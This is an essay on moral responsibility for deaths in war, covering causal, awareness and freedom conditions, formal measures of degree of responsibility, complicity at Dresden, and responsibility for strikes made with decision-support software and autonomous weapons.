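# Moral responsibility for killing in war: causal connection, foreseeability and free choice

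## The three conditions and what they are meant to show

The question of moral responsibility for killing in war is who, if anyone, deserves praise or blame for a death in armed conflict. The candidates were once the soldier who fired and the officer who gave the order, both fairly close to the killing. In a modern air strike, they may also include a pilot on another continent, an analyst who has watched the targeted building for a week, and the engineers whose program put it on a list of targets.

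A person is morally responsible for an act, or for its outcome, when she is open to justified praise or blame for it. Philosophers commonly test for this by asking whether she helped to bring the outcome about, whether she could see it coming, and whether she acted freely. Merel Noorman sets out the test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), where she writes that most analyses share at least these three conditions, whatever else they dispute. Applied to a killing, they come to this:

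- The causal condition: the person's act or omission must have contributed to the death.
- The awareness condition: the person must have known, or been reasonably able to foresee, that the act might lead to the death.
- The freedom condition: the person must have been able to choose whether to act, and outside forces must not have wholly determined what she did.

Noorman words the causal condition more strongly, adding that the person usually needs some control over events and that it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have avoided by acting differently. This combines contributing to an outcome with having control over it. Suppose an army driver's brakes fail without warning and her truck kills a comrade. Her driving contributed to his death, although once the brakes failed she could do nothing to prevent it. It is clearer to say that she meets the causal condition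 but is excused because she had no way of foreseeing the failure.

Noorman credits the list to *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984), by the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, and to Andrew Eshleman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Responsibility* (2001). As Chernilo explains in *Responsibility*, Jonas derives human responsibility for nature and future generations from human power over them. Eshleman's entry matches the list only loosely, because he describes two conditions rather than three, control and knowledge, and finds both in Aristotle.

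### Aristotle on voluntary action

In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle begins by observing that we praise and blame people for voluntary acts, but pardon or even pity them for involuntary ones. He thinks an act is involuntary if it results from compulsion or from ignorance of particular facts. An act is compelled only if its source lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries him off. The relevant facts include what he is doing, to whom, and with what instrument. Aristotle's examples of such ignorance are a man who fires a catapult when he wants to show how it works, Merope, who mistakes her own son for an enemy, and someone who handles a sharp spear believing that its point has a button on it.

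From these cases, Aristotle concludes that an act is voluntary when its origin is in the agent and he is aware of the particular circumstances. The freedom condition developed from the first requirement and the awareness condition from the second. Aristotle does not list causation separately, presumably because he is already discussing things that somebody did.

Aristotle accepts only ignorance of the facts as an excuse, not ignorance of what is right. A soldier who shoots a surrendering man because smoke hides his raised hands may have an excuse, but a soldier who sees the hands and believes that killing prisoners is permissible has none. Ignorance is also no excuse for a man who brought it on himself. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, and he notes that people punish ignorance that comes from carelessness, since the offender could have taken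 care. The awareness condition likewise covers what a person could reasonably have foreseen as well as what she knew. Aristotle also requires regret, which Noorman does not. If a man acts in error and feels no pain about it afterwards, Aristotle calls the act "not voluntary" rather than "involuntary".

Aristotle finds threats a harder case. He imagines a tyrant who holds a man's parents and children and will kill them unless the man does something base. He compares this to throwing cargo overboard in a storm, which nobody wants to do for its own sake but any sensible person chooses at the time. He calls such acts mixed, but nearer to voluntary than involuntary, because the man still moves his own limbs. Pardon may be right when the pressure is more than human nature can bear, though he thinks a person should die rather than commit certain acts. So someone under threat can meet the freedom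 condition, read strictly, and still have a claim to leniency, which means the three conditions don't cover every excuse.

Much the same pair of ideas survives in modern legal theory. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart based responsibility on the capacity to grasp what bears on one's action and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces both capacities back to Aristotle.

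### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Hart also distinguished four senses of "responsibility": role, causal, liability and capacity. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, lists them. For a killing in war, people most often confuse causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, and a single hypothetical case can involve all four.

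An artillery battery receives an order to shell an enemy mortar. A clerk types the coordinates and swaps two digits. A lieutenant is supposed to check all coordinates before they go to the guns, but his shift is nearly over and he approves these without checking them. A gunner, who cannot see the target and has no reason to doubt the numbers, fires. The shell kills a farmer in his yard.

The clerk, the lieutenant and the gunner are all causally responsible, because each contributed to the death. Causal responsibility implies no judgement. In Eshleman's example, heavy spring rain can be responsible in this sense for lush vegetation. The lieutenant also has role responsibility, because checking was his duty before anything went wrong and would have been even if the shell had hit the mortar. Legal responsibility depends on the law in force and on what can be proved in court. The state might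 owe the farmer's family compensation even if no official did anything blameworthy, and the lieutenant might escape prosecution because the relevant offence requires intent. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, whatever the courts do. The gunner seems to deserve none. The lieutenant deserves some, and perhaps the clerk does too, depending on how careless the typing was.

These senses are still connected. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter on whether anyone answers for the errors of artificial intelligence, argues that moral responsibility always rests on causal responsibility in a broad sense that includes giving an order. The chapter also ties role responsibility to moral responsibility, since a person who neglects a duty becomes a candidate for disapproval. That seems right about the neglect itself, because the lieutenant would be open to blame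 for skipping the check even if the shell had landed in an empty field. But the lieutenant can be blamed for the farmer's death only if the farmer died and the lieutenant was causally linked to the death.

### What passing the test establishes

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it is enough by itself to produce the outcome. A rifle cannot fire without a round in the chamber, so the round is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because someone must also release the safety catch and pull the trigger. Several necessary conditions may be sufficient together.

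Noorman's phrase "at least" presents the three conditions as necessary. If they are, a suspect who fails any one of them is not morally responsible for the death, while a suspect who meets all three may be, depending on what else responsibility requires. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a bolder claim, calling causal responsibility, autonomy and knowledge the classical "sufficient" conditions. Sufficiency is much harder to defend, since a single counterexample defeats it. Anton (2016), in *Sculpting Character*, argues that even the two Aristotelian criteria for voluntary action have troubling exceptions and must be supplemented by another of Aristotle's ideas, that the act was up to the agent.

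Specifying what the three conditions are meant to be sufficient for resolves part of the disagreement. Suppose a man runs at the gate of a field hospital with a live grenade. Only shooting him will stop him, and the law permits the sentry to shoot. She kills him, knowing that her shot will do so, and nobody forces her to fire. She meets all three conditions as plainly as any murderer does, but she deserves no blame.

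On the definition used here, the sentry is morally responsible for the death because the killing is hers to answer for, even though she has a good answer. The 2025 chapter allows for this by treating a responsible person as a rightful candidate for praise or blame, though neither need follow. In the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Matthew Talbert notes that some philosophers accept responsible conduct that earns neither, and he describes blame as a response to wrong or bad conduct. Whether the sentry did wrong is therefore a further question, and answering it requires a view about when killing in war is permissible. The law alone doesn't settle it, since a lawful killing can still be wrong.

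One could build wrongdoing into the test by drawing on the older encyclopedia entry, which discusses both Hart's capacity responsibility and an analysis of fault by the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Capacity responsibility is the general ability to understand what the rules require, to reason about them and to act accordingly. Feinberg's analysis requires that the act caused the harm; that the agent was at fault, because the act intentionally or negligently made harm inappropriately likely; and that the harm was of the sort that the act made likely. If a soldier leaves a crate of grenades unguarded and a passer-by trips over it and breaks his neck, the third requirement is not met, because the soldier was careless about a different danger. Adding capacity and fault to Noorman's three conditions gives five: moral capacity, causation, awareness, freedom and wrongdoing.

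The capacity requirement matters in war. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* includes the case of an army officer who arms a child soldier, and the child then kills innocent civilians. The child pulled the trigger, and may have known that the gun would kill and wanted to fire it. Most people would still hold the officer responsible rather than the child, and the capacity requirement explains why.

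Wrongdoing is a more doubtful addition. Feinberg was analysing the fault that underlies liability for harm, so his condition suits a test for blame but makes no sense in a test for praise. A medic who crosses open ground to save a wounded enemy is responsible for the rescue and has done nothing wrong. The shorter list works for both praise and blame, but it does not distinguish the sentry from the murderer.

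### Excuses, justifications and degrees

The sentry, unlike the murderer, has a justification, a reason why the act was not wrong in the circumstances. The gunner did wrong when she shelled and killed the farmer in his yard, and nothing about the circumstances made it right. But she has an excuse, a reason why a person is not to blame, or is less to blame, for a wrong act. In discussing Hart, the course notes for Pomona College's *PHILOSOPHY 34* likewise treat people who act in ignorance as excused for doing wrong, and people who kill in self-defence as justified.

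Someone who offers an excuse typically denies awareness ("I didn't know there was anyone inside") or freedom ("they would have shot me"). Someone who offers a justification disputes none of the three conditions. A denial of causation ("my shell landed somewhere else") is neither an excuse nor a justification, because the speaker denies having had any part in the death. Talbert adds exempt agents, a category from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), though the terms "excuse" and "exemption" for the contrast come from a later philosopher, Gary Watson. An excuse doesn't affect a person's general standing as a responsible agent, whereas others cannot reasonably demand better behaviour from an exempt person, such as a very young child.

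Excuses can also be partial, which suggests that responsibility comes in degrees. Noorman observes that people attribute more autonomy to an adult than to a child, and less to someone under the influence of peer pressure or addiction. Foresight varies too, from near certainty to faint suspicion.

The 2025 chapter compares two soldiers. The first kills a terror suspect with a working 9-mm pistol and is entirely, or at least largely, responsible for the death. The second sits far from the war zone and gives a semi-autonomous drone a description of the suspect. The drone searches the area, and the soldier assesses the result and orders it to fire. Because of a manufacturing defect in the drone, the strike kills the wrong man. The chapter concludes that the second soldier is still responsible, but less so, because he played a smaller causal role. That explanation is open to doubt. His order was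 as necessary to the death as a trigger pull. He lacked accurate information about whom he was killing, which looks more like a weakness in awareness than in causation. The chapter's conclusion also relies on what most people would probably feel about the case, which is some evidence that responsibility comes in degrees but hardly a way to measure them.

### The people in a strike, and the loop

In a modern strike, these questions apply to people in several jobs. An analyst studies video, intercepted calls and maps, and writes up why a building appears to be a military target. A decision-support system, software that gathers data and proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve, may do part of that work. A commander sets the aim of the operation, decides how much danger to civilians is acceptable and orders the use of the weapon. An operator controls the weapon or approves its targets,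 and may be flying a drone from a ground station halfway across the world. Years earlier, designers decided what data the software would use, what its screen would show and how much testing was enough. One person may do two of these jobs, or a dozen people may share one. The resulting difficulty of determining who is responsible for what is known as the problem of many hands.

The software counts here only as a cause. Noorman reports that most philosophers would not call current computers moral agents if that meant holding them morally responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that blame is pointless if its target cannot feel it or otherwise be affected by it.

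Military writers use the image of a loop to describe the human role in the final decision. With a human in the loop, the weapon needs a person's approval before it engages a target. A human on the loop can stop an engagement that otherwise goes ahead. With the human out of the loop, the weapon is autonomous, which means that once somebody has activated it, it selects and engages targets without further human action. This is the engineer's sense of "autonomous", which, as Noorman points out, implies nothing about free will or moral judgement. The Kargu-2 drone may be an example. According to a United Nations panel of experts on Libya, it may have hunted down retreating soldiers with no data link to an operator. Some philosophers hold that when an autonomous weapon kills someone, there can be a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame.

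The arrangements differ in what happens if the operator falls asleep at her desk. If she is in the loop, the weapon does not fire. If she is on the loop, it fires, and her part in the death is an omission. If nobody is in or on the loop, the weapon fires whether or not anyone is awake. The labels specify very little else. For example, an operator in the loop may have an hour to study the original video, or a few seconds to look at a coloured box on a map.

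## What it is to cause a death in war

The usual test of causation is the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause of a death if the victim would have lived without it. In the artillery case, the clerk, the lieutenant and the gunner all meet this test, as would any neighbour who talked the farmer into staying at home that day. The test counts a great many people as causes of the death, but this is a minor problem here because the awareness condition excludes most of them from moral responsibility.

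A worse fault of the but-for test is that it can leave out people who caused a death. Suppose ten soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Every bullet hits him, and any one of them would have killed him. If any one soldier had not fired, the other nine bullets would still have killed the prisoner, so on the but-for test that soldier's shot was not a cause. The test therefore implies that nobody caused his death.

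Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when several causes were each enough to bring it about. An army that sends two missiles at one car, in case the first fails, can overdetermine a death. If the but-for test were all there is to causation, soldiers could escape the causal condition for responsibility by making sure that someone else's attack was also enough to kill the victim.

### Changing more than one thing at a time

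In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern avoid the problem by using a definition of causation that Halpern had developed earlier with Judea Pearl. It starts from a structural causal model, a list of variables with equations that give the value of each one in terms of the others. For the firing squad, each soldier has a variable that is 1 if she fires and 0 if she doesn't. Another variable is 1 if the prisoner dies, and its equation makes it 1 whenever at least one soldier fires. The equation covers every combination, including those that never happened, so we can change several variables at once and work out the result.

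Under the but-for test, we remove only the suspect's own act and see whether the outcome changes. Halpern and Pearl let us change other things first. Roughly, they count an act as a cause if there is some contingency in which the outcome would have depended on it. If the other nine soldiers had held their fire, the prisoner's death would have depended on the shot fired by the soldier on the far left, so her actual shot is a cause of his death. By the same reasoning, each of the other nine shots is also a cause.

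The definition has to limit which contingencies we can imagine, or it would count people who had no part in the outcome as causes. In a case that Chockler and Halpern borrow, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If we imagine that Suzy didn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy, yet Billy did not break it. The definition therefore requires the imagined contingency to fit what actually happened between the act and the outcome. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, his throw makes no difference. The definition gives the right answer only with a good model, though. If the model includes who threw but not whose rock hit, Billy also counts as a cause.

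Chockler and Halpern then turn the definition into a measure. Let k be the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on a person's act. Her degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if her act was not a cause at all. In their election example, when a candidate wins 6–5, any one of his voters could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. When he wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote matters, so each has degree 1/6. In the firing squad, nine soldiers must hold their fire before the prisoner's death depends on the remaining soldier's shot, so each has degree 1/10. A soldier who shoots the prisoner alone has degree 1.

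In a variant that Chockler and Halpern credit to the philosopher Tim Williamson, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live round, the rest have blanks, and none of them knows who has which. The marksman with the live round has degree of responsibility 1, because the prisoner would have lived if she had not fired, and the other nine have degree 0. To reflect what the marksmen knew, Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given her beliefs before she acts. Each marksman thinks there is a one in ten chance that her degree of responsibility is 1 and a nine in ten chance that it is 0, so her degree of blame is 1/10.

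Responsibility and blame can take opposite values. A marksman who has the live round but is certain that hers is a blank has responsibility 1 and blame 0. One who has a blank but is certain that it is the live round has responsibility 0 and blame 1. "Responsibility" in this sense is close to causal responsibility, and "blame" combines it with awareness.

### Whether company dilutes a killing

On this measure, an officer could reduce each soldier's responsibility for an unlawful execution just by ordering more soldiers to fire. A lone soldier has degree 1, ten soldiers have 1/10 each, and a hundred have 1/100 each. But in all three cases, each soldier fires a fatal bullet into the prisoner with the same intention. It is hard to believe that a soldier is less responsible for the murder because others fired too.

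On Chockler and Halpern's account, the total amount of responsibility is not fixed. The six voters who carry an election 6–5 have degree 1 each, which adds up to six. But suppose the prisoner wears armour that only ten simultaneous hits can defeat. Each shot is now necessary, so each soldier has degree 1. Soldiers who could kill only by acting together are then ten times as responsible as soldiers who could each have killed alone, which seems the wrong way round if the number is supposed to track guilt.

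Chockler (2016), however, reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. People do feel less responsible when they act with others, but they may be wrong to, and the feeling does not follow the formula closely. As Chockler and Halpern admit, a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 vote may feel that her responsibility is more diffuse than that of someone who wins a vote 1–0, although both have degree of responsibility 1.

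Chockler and Halpern acknowledge these limits. They quote a principle of American injury law under which a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because somebody else also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure. They also say that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter morally. On their account, President Truman was certainly partly responsible, and to blame, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether he acted reprehensibly depends on what else he could have done.

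For a killing in war, the useful part of the theory is its test of whether an act was a cause. Any degree above 0 means that it was, so all ten soldiers meet the causal condition. The fraction measures redundancy, and there is no good reason to multiply anyone's blame by it.

### Beckers's definition

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a later definition and tests it mainly on examples about assassins. He begins with the NESS test from law, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which restates the structural approach, describes this test as perhaps that approach's closest relative in legal writing. An act passes the test if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together guarantee the death but would not guarantee it without the act. In the firing squad example, a set containing only one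 soldier's shot guarantees the death, and removing that shot leaves an empty set, which guarantees nothing. Each shot is therefore a cause, whatever the other soldiers do.

Beckers shows that the plain NESS test also gives a wrong result. Two assassins are waiting for the same victim. If the quicker one fired, the victim would collapse and the slower one's bullet would pass over him. She doesn't fire, and the slower assassin's bullet kills him. Her not firing is part of a set of conditions that guarantees that bullet hits, so under the plain test it caused the death. Beckers avoids this result by adding that an act is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have caused the death by the same route or part of that route. Had the quicker assassin fired, she would have killed the victim by part of the same route, so holding her fire was not a cause.

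The definition of causation can matter a good deal for soldiers. Beckers discusses a case from Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders his obedient followers to join him in shooting someone, and each shot alone is enough to kill. On a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, the leader is the only cause, because the followers fire if and only if he does. Rosenberg and Glymour call that "morally intolerable". On Beckers's definition, each follower who fires is also a cause.

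To be responsible, the person must also have believed that by acting differently she could make the death less likely, or at least make herself less likely to cause it without making the death itself more likely. The second alternative applies to a soldier in a firing squad who is certain that her nine companions will fire. She cannot save the prisoner, but she can avoid killing him.

Beckers's degree of responsibility is the amount by which the person's best alternative would have lowered the probability of the death, plus α times the amount by which it would have lowered the probability of her causing it. The weight α represents how much causing the death matters in itself, and Beckers does not fix its value. The table gives both measures for four squads, assuming that all the soldiers fire at once and that each is certain the others will.

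| Squad | But-for causes | Chockler and Halpern | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soldier | The soldier | 1 | 1 + α |
| Ten soldiers, any one hit fatal | None | 1/10 each | α each |
| Ten soldiers, ten hits needed | All ten | 1 each | 1 + α each |
| Ten soldiers, one unknowingly has the only live round | Only that soldier | 1 for her, 0 for the others | (1 + α)/10 for her, 0 for the others |

On Beckers's measure, the soldier on the far left has degree α whether nine or ninety-nine others fire beside her. This only partly answers the objection about dilution, because her degree is still lower than that of a soldier who kills alone, and much lower if α is small. Anyone who thinks the two are equally guilty would need to base that judgment on something other than the probabilities.

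### Dresden and taking part

The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases moral responsibility on what people intend to do together. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Drawing on a discussion of the case with Kutz, Levine writes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that about 1,000 aircraft carried 8,000 crewmen, and that the firestorm probably killed 35,000 civilians in one night without bringing victory over Nazism any closer. Levine adds that the same number would have died if 999 bombers had flown. Each crewman could therefore truthfully say that he made no difference and could not have prevented what happened.

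Kutz (2000), in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, argues that if people are accountable only for the difference they make, and no individual made a difference, then no individual is accountable. Since a group consists only of individuals, nobody is accountable for the firestorm. Kutz finds this conclusion unacceptable and rejects its first premise. He replaces it with the Complicity Principle, which Pauer-Studer quotes in full in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Under this principle, a person who intentionally participates in a wrong that others do is accountable for what they do together, whatever difference she made herself.

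A participatory intention is an individual's intention to do her part in something that a group is doing. Kutz illustrates this with a picnic. One person buys the wine and another buys the cheese, and neither purchase makes sense except as part of a picnic that both of them want. Each is the sole author of one purchase, but both can say "we had a picnic". In the same way, a bomb aimer over Dresden is the sole author of releasing his own bombs and shares authorship of the firestorm with many others. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, holds that taking part intentionally is enough to make him accountable in some form. The form depends on his position and on who is holding him to account.

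Levine thinks that nobody should accuse the crewmen of homicide, but that they have a lasting moral connection to the dead that someone at home in Iowa does not. They owe regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. He answers a critical review by the legal philosopher John Gardner by pointing out that Kutz accepts that people who directly cause a harm are specially accountable for it. Levine reads Kutz as treating complicity as an addition to that accountability.

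The obvious objection to Kutz is that he drops causation from the basis of accountability too early. He argues that because no crewman made a difference, the crewmen's link to the firestorm must be non-causal. The firing squad shows that this does not follow, because a redundant shot is still a cause. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 of the 1,000 aircraft would have been enough to start the firestorm. A hundred other crews would have had to stay at home before any one crew's bombs became decisive, so on Chockler and Halpern's measure each crew's degree of responsibility is 1/101. That is small but not zero. A small share of a very large harm can also still be large, since 35,000 deaths spread evenly over 1,000 aircraft come to 35 for each.

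Gardner argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that accomplices, like the people who commit the wrong, make a causal difference to the world, and that they do so through the people they help.

The real disagreement between Kutz and his critics is about a crew whose bomb release jams over the city, and whose presence encourages nobody and draws no fire away from other aircraft. They took part in the raid as fully as anyone, so on Kutz's principle they are accountable for the firestorm. By the causal condition, they are not responsible for any of the deaths, though they can still be blamed for trying. The causal verdict seems to describe the crew's position more accurately. But Kutz explains why their attempt ties them to this particular atrocity, and the causal condition does not. *Problematic Accountability*, another chapter of the same book, contrasts the bombers with individual polluters,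 who also make no significant difference but do not intend to take part in a shared act of pollution.

Relying on intention creates its own problem, because people can describe their intentions narrowly. Kutz discusses Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings who develops technology in a university laboratory with Defense Department money. She might say that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes no sense unless she is also contributing to the Department's larger purpose. Pauer-Studer objects that his reply depends on psychology, and that some people can keep their work and its larger purpose apart in their minds. She would ask instead whether the person's account of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution that defines it. An intelligence analyst would find this test harder to evade, since an air force's purposes do not depend on how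 she thinks about her work.

### Two pilots and a faulty fuse

If a crew whose bombs never fell can be as blameworthy as the others, perhaps causing a death never adds to anyone's blame. Demirtas (2023) defends this view in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*. He uses "internalism" to mean that how much praise or blame a person deserves depends only on factors internal to her.

Take two pilots who fly on the same night. Each knows that the house below is full of sleeping civilians, each wants to kill them, and nobody is forcing either to do it. Both release a bomb. One bomb explodes and kills a family. The other has a faulty fuse and buries itself in the garden. Demirtas's argument, applied to them, runs as follows:

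1. Only three things could ground a pilot's blame: his control over what he did, his awareness of it, and what he caused. (Motives may matter too, but they are also internal.)
2. What he caused does not affect how much blame he deserves.
3. What he caused is not part of what makes him blameworthy.
4. His control and his awareness depend only on factors internal to him.
5. So his blame depends only on internal factors, and since the pilots are alike in all of these, they are equally to blame.

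The fourth premise is less odd than it looks. The pilot with the faulty fuse believed falsely that his bomb would explode, and his mistake does nothing to excuse him. The awareness needed for responsibility therefore does not seem to require a true belief, which would depend on facts about the outside world. Demirtas argues that control doesn't depend on the outside world either, because even if free will requires some freedom from prior causes, only the pilot's own mental states must have that freedom.

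Demirtas defends the second premise by attacking resultant moral luck, the idea that the way things happen to turn out can change how much blame a person deserves. Most people who believe in it start from the idea that a murderer deserves much more blame than someone who tries to murder and fails. Imagine a large group of assassins, each of whom contributes a tiny amount to one death. If the extra blame for killing depends on the size of the contribution, each assassin deserves barely more blame than someone who tried and failed. But the assassins are murderers, so this contradicts the idea that murderers deserve much more. Demirtas also cites an experiment by Kneer and Machery (2019), which found that ordinary moral judgements do not support resultant luck.

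The case of the assassins is a problem only for someone who thinks blame depends on the size of a person's causal contribution. A believer in resultant luck could instead say that everyone who causes a death bears the full extra blame, however many others also caused it, as the firing squad case suggested. The case of the pilots supports the second premise better. The only difference between the two men is a fuse that neither made or inspected, and it would be strange if a manufacturing fault made one less wicked than the other.

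Demirtas gives two arguments for the third premise. First, he describes a man who decides to throw a rock at someone and has begun to move his arm when a gust of wind pushes his arm back. The man is blameworthy even though he never throws the rock. Demirtas argues that whatever makes him blameworthy also makes a man whose rock hits blameworthy, so the hit is redundant. Second, if outcomes do not affect the amount of blame, that amount is settled as soon as the man sets out to throw. Demirtas says it would be odd for the amount to be settled before everything that makes the man blameworthy is in place, just as it would be odd for a friendship to have a certain strength before it exists.

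A critic can accept the second premise and still resist the third by distinguishing how much blame a person deserves from how many things he deserves it for. The pilots are equally to blame, but the one whose bomb exploded is to blame for releasing it and for the deaths of the people in the house, while the other is to blame only for releasing his. Beckers makes the same distinction in a case where the quicker of two assassins kills the victim and the slower one's bullet misses. Beckers writes that the slower assassin is not responsible for the death, although what he did is still blameworthy.

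This reply also resolves the problem of timing. If the first pilot's bomb has a delayed fuse that runs until morning, he is already fully blameworthy while he flies home, because he has released a bomb on a sleeping family. When the family dies at dawn, he has something further to answer for, although he has become no worse, and there is no paradox in this. Demirtas's point about redundancy is stronger, because we can explain why the pilot deserves blame at all without mentioning the deaths. But we must mention them to explain why he deserves blame for these deaths, and anyone who asks who was responsible for a killing is asking about particular deaths.

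The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Demirtas allows that causing harm may affect what a person must take responsibility for afterwards, and he denies that internalism rules out duties of repair or just punishment. So both sides can agree that the relatives of the dead have a claim on the first pilot that nobody has on the second.

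## Whether the human in the loop causes the death

Each of the two pilots released his bomb himself. An operator who approves a target on a screen is one of several people involved in the strike, along with analysts, engineers, a commander and perhaps a pilot. Each of them, including the operator, may feel that they contributed almost nothing to the death.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named this difficulty "the problem of many hands". He observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Two common responses are to blame whoever is highest in the hierarchy and to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks that both distort the idea of responsibility. He would instead judge each official by much the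 same three conditions as Noorman uses.

Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that blaming only the organisation either makes all its members equally blameworthy or excuses them all. He criticises the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately blaming no individual in its 567-page report on how the government had failed to prevent them. One of the commission's chairmen later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission.

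Thompson borrows from Joel Feinberg a distinction between being a causal factor and being "the cause". A person is a causal factor if her act was one of the conditions that produced the outcome. Calling one factor "the cause" requires a further judgement, often about what we expect of a person in that position. An oil company executive's failures may contribute less to a spill than mistakes on the rig, but if he neglected his duty, we can still cite him as one of the most important causes. So everyone involved in a strike might truthfully say "I was not the cause", even though each of them was a cause. Thompson treats causation only as a threshold for responsibility, and how much responsibility a person has above it depends on her knowledge and freedom.

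Many hands can even make the causal question easier. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, Noorman describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up on accident reports all played a part, and any one of them might not have been fatal without the others. Noorman uses the case to show how hard it is to identify who is to blame. But if the deaths required all of those failures, each was a but-for cause, so the people behind them meet the but-for test, unlike the soldiers in the firing squad.

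It is also easier to identify who caused an outcome if we describe it narrowly. Thompson notes that we may find no individual who caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but may well find people who caused the failure to take the usual safety precautions. Likewise, nobody in an air force may be a but-for cause of a campaign's civilian deaths as a whole, but somebody approved the strike on a particular house at a particular time.

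### A later act by another person

A commander might accept all this and still argue that his subordinate's free choice came between his order and the death. Lawyers have a principle of this kind, known as *novus actus interveniens* (Latin for "a new intervening act"), under which a later free and informed act by somebody else breaks the causal chain. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, lists what English and American law requires of the second person:

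- She acts after the first person, not alongside him.
- Her act contributes significantly to the harm.
- The first person did not supply her motive.
- She is highly culpable, usually because she intended the harm and sometimes because she was reckless. Negligence is not enough.
- She controls her own movements, unlike someone who is asleep or under hypnosis.
- Threats, natural necessity and legal duty do not compel her.
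- She is a responsible agent, so not a young child, insane or very drunk.

Suppose a commander orders a sniper to shoot a man at a window, and she does. He supplied her motive, and she probably had a legal duty to obey, so her shot does not break the chain of causation between his order and the death. If the order was plainly unlawful, she had no such duty, but he still supplied the motive. But if he orders her to guard a prisoner and she shoots the prisoner out of hatred, she kills for her own reasons, and his order is not a legal cause of the death. He may still have to answer for posting her there if he knew about the hatred.

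The fourth requirement affects everyone who worked on a target before the operator saw it. If an analyst wrongly reports that a house is a barracks and the operator approves the strike without reading the file, the operator's negligence does not break the chain of causation, and the analyst remains a legal as well as a factual cause. If the operator instead recognises children on the video and approves the strike because she wants them dead, the chain back to the analyst probably breaks.

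"Break" is a misleading word, though. In his separate version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, John Gardner imagines a stabbed man who would survive if he reached hospital, but who drowns when a bridge collapses under his ambulance. The stabbing contributed to the drowning by putting him in the ambulance. The law recognises this but does not hold the attacker responsible for that death. Gardner suspects that this limit on responsibility depends partly on which risks a person ought to bear, and that we bear more of the risk when we give others a reason to do something than when we merely give them an opportunity to do it.

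The causal condition requires only a contribution, so a commander meets it whether or not a subordinate's act breaks the legal chain of causation. Gardner's distinction between giving someone a reason and giving them an opportunity is more useful for deciding who should answer for the death. A commander's order gives a sniper a reason to fire, while a gunsmith gives her only the opportunity. The engineers behind a decision-support system are harder to classify, because the operator approves one house as a target rather than the one next door on the basis of their software's recommendation. In that respect, they resemble the commander more than the gunsmith.

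Neither the commander nor the operator can reduce their own causal contribution to the death by pointing to the other's. In Gardner's example, a man who is squeamish about killing gets someone else to pull the trigger, and the person who pulls it makes the same causal contribution as if the squeamish man did not exist.

### When a machine selects the target

A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon seems to have a better argument that he did not cause the death, because neither he nor anyone else chose the victim. Could the weapon's selection of a target break the causal chain between his act and the death, as a person's decision can?

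It fails at least two of Moore's requirements, since a weapon is neither culpable nor a responsible agent. St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a note from the US Army Research Laboratory, conclude that we must trace a robot's behaviour to the people who designed it, programmed it and set it going. Miller (2025) places moral responsibility on those who chose to deploy a weapon when they knew, or should have known, that its effects were unpredictable. (He also wants to prohibit weapons with no human in or on the loop, so one can oppose these weapons without believing that nobody answers for them.)

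Wood (2026) compares such a weapon to a thermostat that measures his body temperature and learns how to keep him comfortable. When he wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the office, which puts a visiting colleague with a medical condition at risk of falling ill. Wood did not know what the thermostat would do at that moment, but it was still under his control, and he was at fault for forgetting about his colleague. He thinks a commander who sets limits on a weapon's use and on its permissible targets can likewise make it an extension of his will, even if he cannot call it back.

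The law already treats simpler machines this way. Gardner notes that a person who kills with a spring-gun, a trap that fires when someone disturbs it, kills directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance, as a revolver with one bullet in six chambers does. The owner of a spring-gun does not know who will come through the door, but that is no reason to think that the gun, rather than its owner, killed the visitor.

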